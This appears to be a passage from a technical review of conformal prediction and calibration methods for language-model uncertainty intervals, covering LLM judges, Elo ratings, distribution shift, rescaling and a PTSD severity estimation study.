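A better test would be to ask each question many times. If the slice moves at random, the lower ends of the 90% intervals should be spread evenly between the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution. For any β, the 5th percentile of those lower ends then exactly equals the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and the 95th percentile of the upper ends equals the full distribution's 95th percentile. The interval between these two values should therefore have 90% coverage, and computing it requires no held-out answers.

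The hypothesis also predicts that the two ends of the interval move up and down together from one response to the next. It would count against the hypothesis if repeated responses barely differed, or if the combined intervals still missed the true value too often, though frequent misses could also mean that the full distribution was wrong. Epstein and colleagues prove that the method works under their assumptions but report no experiment that tests it.

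### Quantities of different sizes

Widening every interval by the same amount makes little sense when the quantities differ greatly in size. Extending each end by 7 kilobytes could make the lower limit negative for a tiny program, but would barely change the interval for a program that uses 500 megabytes. FermiEval avoids this problem because its answers are already powers of ten. For other positive quantities, the developer can compute the scores on logarithms. If the required score is ln 1.5, an interval of 40 to 60 becomes 27 to 90, and one of 4 million to 6 million becomes 2.7 million to 9 million.

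Another option is to measure each error relative to the width of the stated interval. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* for 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, whose answers ranged from small proportions to values in the thousands. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The stated 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. After correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset.

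The intervals typically had to become 4 to 10 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues report widening them by a factor of typically 2 to 5, but their formula extends the interval on each side of the estimate by that factor times the full stated width.

They also recommend at least 15 held-out cases for each model and subject, which is fewer than the 19 needed for a 95% guarantee. Their own groups had about 30 cases each, so the correction was the largest score in each group, and one unusual question could determine the width of every interval in that group.

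### Intervals for scores from language-model judges

Several recent papers apply conformal prediction to language models that grade text. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine conformal methods for three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each method used the log probabilities that a judge gave to the ratings 1 to 5 to produce an interval meant to contain the human rating. They fitted the intervals on half of each dataset, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

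On 1,600 summaries, most methods came close to the target of 90% coverage. For example, GPT-4o mini with a method called R2CCP reached 89.7% when rating relevance, but its intervals were 1.97 points wide, about half of the 1-to-5 scale. On reasoning tasks, some methods exceeded 90% only with intervals that spanned almost the whole scale.

Other methods fell well short of the target coverage on the reasoning tasks. One averaged between 69% and 79% on the four datasets with GPT-4o mini. Sheng and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the small datasets, which have about 200 examples each, and found that coverage rose with more held-out cases. But the conformal guarantee, which is an average over random splits, also holds for small datasets. A large average shortfall therefore suggests a departure from the standard procedure, perhaps using the same cases to fit the predictor and compute the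 correction.

Ratings are discrete, so rounding the ends of an interval outwards to the nearest possible rating can make it include a true rating that fell just outside. For one combination of judge, method and dataset, this kind of adjustment raised coverage from 86% to 96%.

The midpoint of the interval was also a better point estimate than the judge's own rating. When GPT-4o mini judged the fluency of summaries, using the midpoint reduced its mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Much of this gain probably comes from correcting a consistent difference between the judge's ratings and the human ones, which the method can learn from the held-out human ratings.

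Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines intervals from several judges by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that tend to agree with the others. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so Liu sets aside another 10% of the data for a second conformal correction. With 200 examples, that is 20 cases, and the correction is the second-largest of their scores.

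Averaging also hides disagreement. If one judge's interval is 1 to 2 and another's is 4 to 5, the equally weighted average is 2.5 to 3.5, which is no wider than either. The second correction then adds the same amount to every interval, whether the judges agreed or not.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) constructs intervals for Elo ratings, which rank models by the results of pairwise comparisons. It divides each error by the rating's estimated standard error before applying the conformal correction. On each of two datasets, a new way of computing the ratings made the intervals 56% narrower on average. The conformal procedure did not change, so the narrower intervals came from more accurate ratings.

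### Average coverage and changing conditions

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that this average can hide large differences between groups. For example, intervals for how strongly drug candidates bind to their target can have the right average coverage but be too narrow for some candidates.

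*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that no method can give an exact coverage guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the data. A developer can still compute a separate correction for each of a few groups, but each group then needs enough held-out cases of its own. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software to measure how far coverage in individual cases is from average coverage.

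The guarantee also assumes that the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Forecasts often violate this assumption because the known answers come from the past. If prediction errors are normal and double in size after a market crisis, 90% intervals fitted before the crisis will contain the outcome only 59% of the time. The answers to old questions may also be in a language model's training data, in which case its errors on those questions will be too small, and so will the correction.

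Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show this loss of coverage on Australian electricity data, where the coverage of standard conformal intervals stayed far below the 90% target for a long stretch. Their remedy gives each held-out case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with more weight on recent cases. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

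Σ wᵢdᵢ/(1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if case i and the new case traded places. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

Suppose 900 old cases have a d of 1 and 100 recent ones have a d of 0. With equal weights, the bound is 900/1,001, or about 90 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing. If the old cases have zero weight, the bound is zero, but only 100 cases remain to fit the correction. The weights must be fixed in advance, and they help most when conditions change gradually. After a sudden change, there are no cases from the new conditions until the first outcomes arrive.

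### When training has erased differences in spread

Rescaling can correct the overall width of a model's distributions, but it cannot identify which inputs are hard if their widths no longer contain that information. The table shows three models that make the same errors on four programs, two easy and two hard. Each cell gives the predicted SD before and after multiplication by the factor from Laves and colleagues' formula. All values are in kilobytes.

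| Program | Error | Model A (factor 10) | Model B (factor 22.4) | Model C (factor 16.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy | 1 | 0.1 → 1 | 0.1 → 2.24 | 0.1 → 1.67 |
| 2, easy | −1 | 0.1 → 1 | 0.1 → 2.24 | 0.3 → 5 |
| 3, hard | 3 | 0.3 → 3 | 0.1 → 2.24 | 0.1 → 1.67 |
| 4, hard | −3 | 0.3 → 3 | 0.1 → 2.24 | 0.3 → 5 |

Model A's SDs were far too small but increased with difficulty in the right proportion, so multiplying them all by one factor corrects them completely. Model B has the same SD for every program, so even after rescaling, its SDs are too large for the easy programs and too small for the hard ones. Model C's SDs vary, but not with difficulty, and its interval for program 3 is narrower than its interval for program 2. If errors on hard programs are normally distributed with an SD of 3, 90% intervals as narrow as the one for program 3 would contain the true value only 64% of the time.

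Rescaling fails if the spread is exactly zero. A model that gives the same number in all 32 samples has an SD of zero, which stays zero whatever factor it is multiplied by. The squared-error reward that Park and colleagues tested pushes a model towards this state because it penalises any variation between samples. Split conformal prediction could restore the average coverage of such a model by adding a fixed amount to each side, but all the intervals would then have the same width. To learn which inputs are hard, the developer would need another source of information, such as a second model trained to predict the size of the errors.

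### Stretching point estimates across people

Some researchers use "calibration" for a different adjustment, which changes the point estimates so that they vary across people or items as much as the true values do. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, had models read transcripts of interviews with 1,437 responders to the World Trade Center attacks. The models estimated each person's score on a questionnaire about the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. An adjustment called predictive redistribution then changed each estimate as follows:

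new estimate = (estimate − mean of estimates)/(SD of estimates) × (SD of true scores) + mean of true scores.

Correcting the uncertainty after training reduced the mean absolute error from 10.95 to 8.25 points for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, but raised it from 7.89 to 8.49 points for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

One reason for the mixed results is that stretching estimates can make them less accurate. If the estimates have the right mean and SD and their correlation with the true scores is r, their mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the true scores. Predicting the mean score for everyone gives an error equal to that variance, so stretched estimates are less accurate than this whenever r is below 0.5, and r was between 0.43 and 0.48 for both models. Llama's improvement therefore probably came from correcting estimates that were too high or too low on average, or too spread out,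 rather than from widening a range that was too narrow.

Kaliosis and colleagues match the spread because, if the estimates cluster around the average, few will exceed the threshold that clinicians use to identify severe cases. But the adjustment requires the mean and SD of the true scores, which a clinic may not know for a new group of patients.

The adjustment also provides no uncertainty estimate for individual patients. The models ran at temperature zero and gave one estimate per patient, which the adjustment replaces with another single number. An interval for a patient would require a further step, such as applying split conformal prediction to the errors for other patients whose scores are known.
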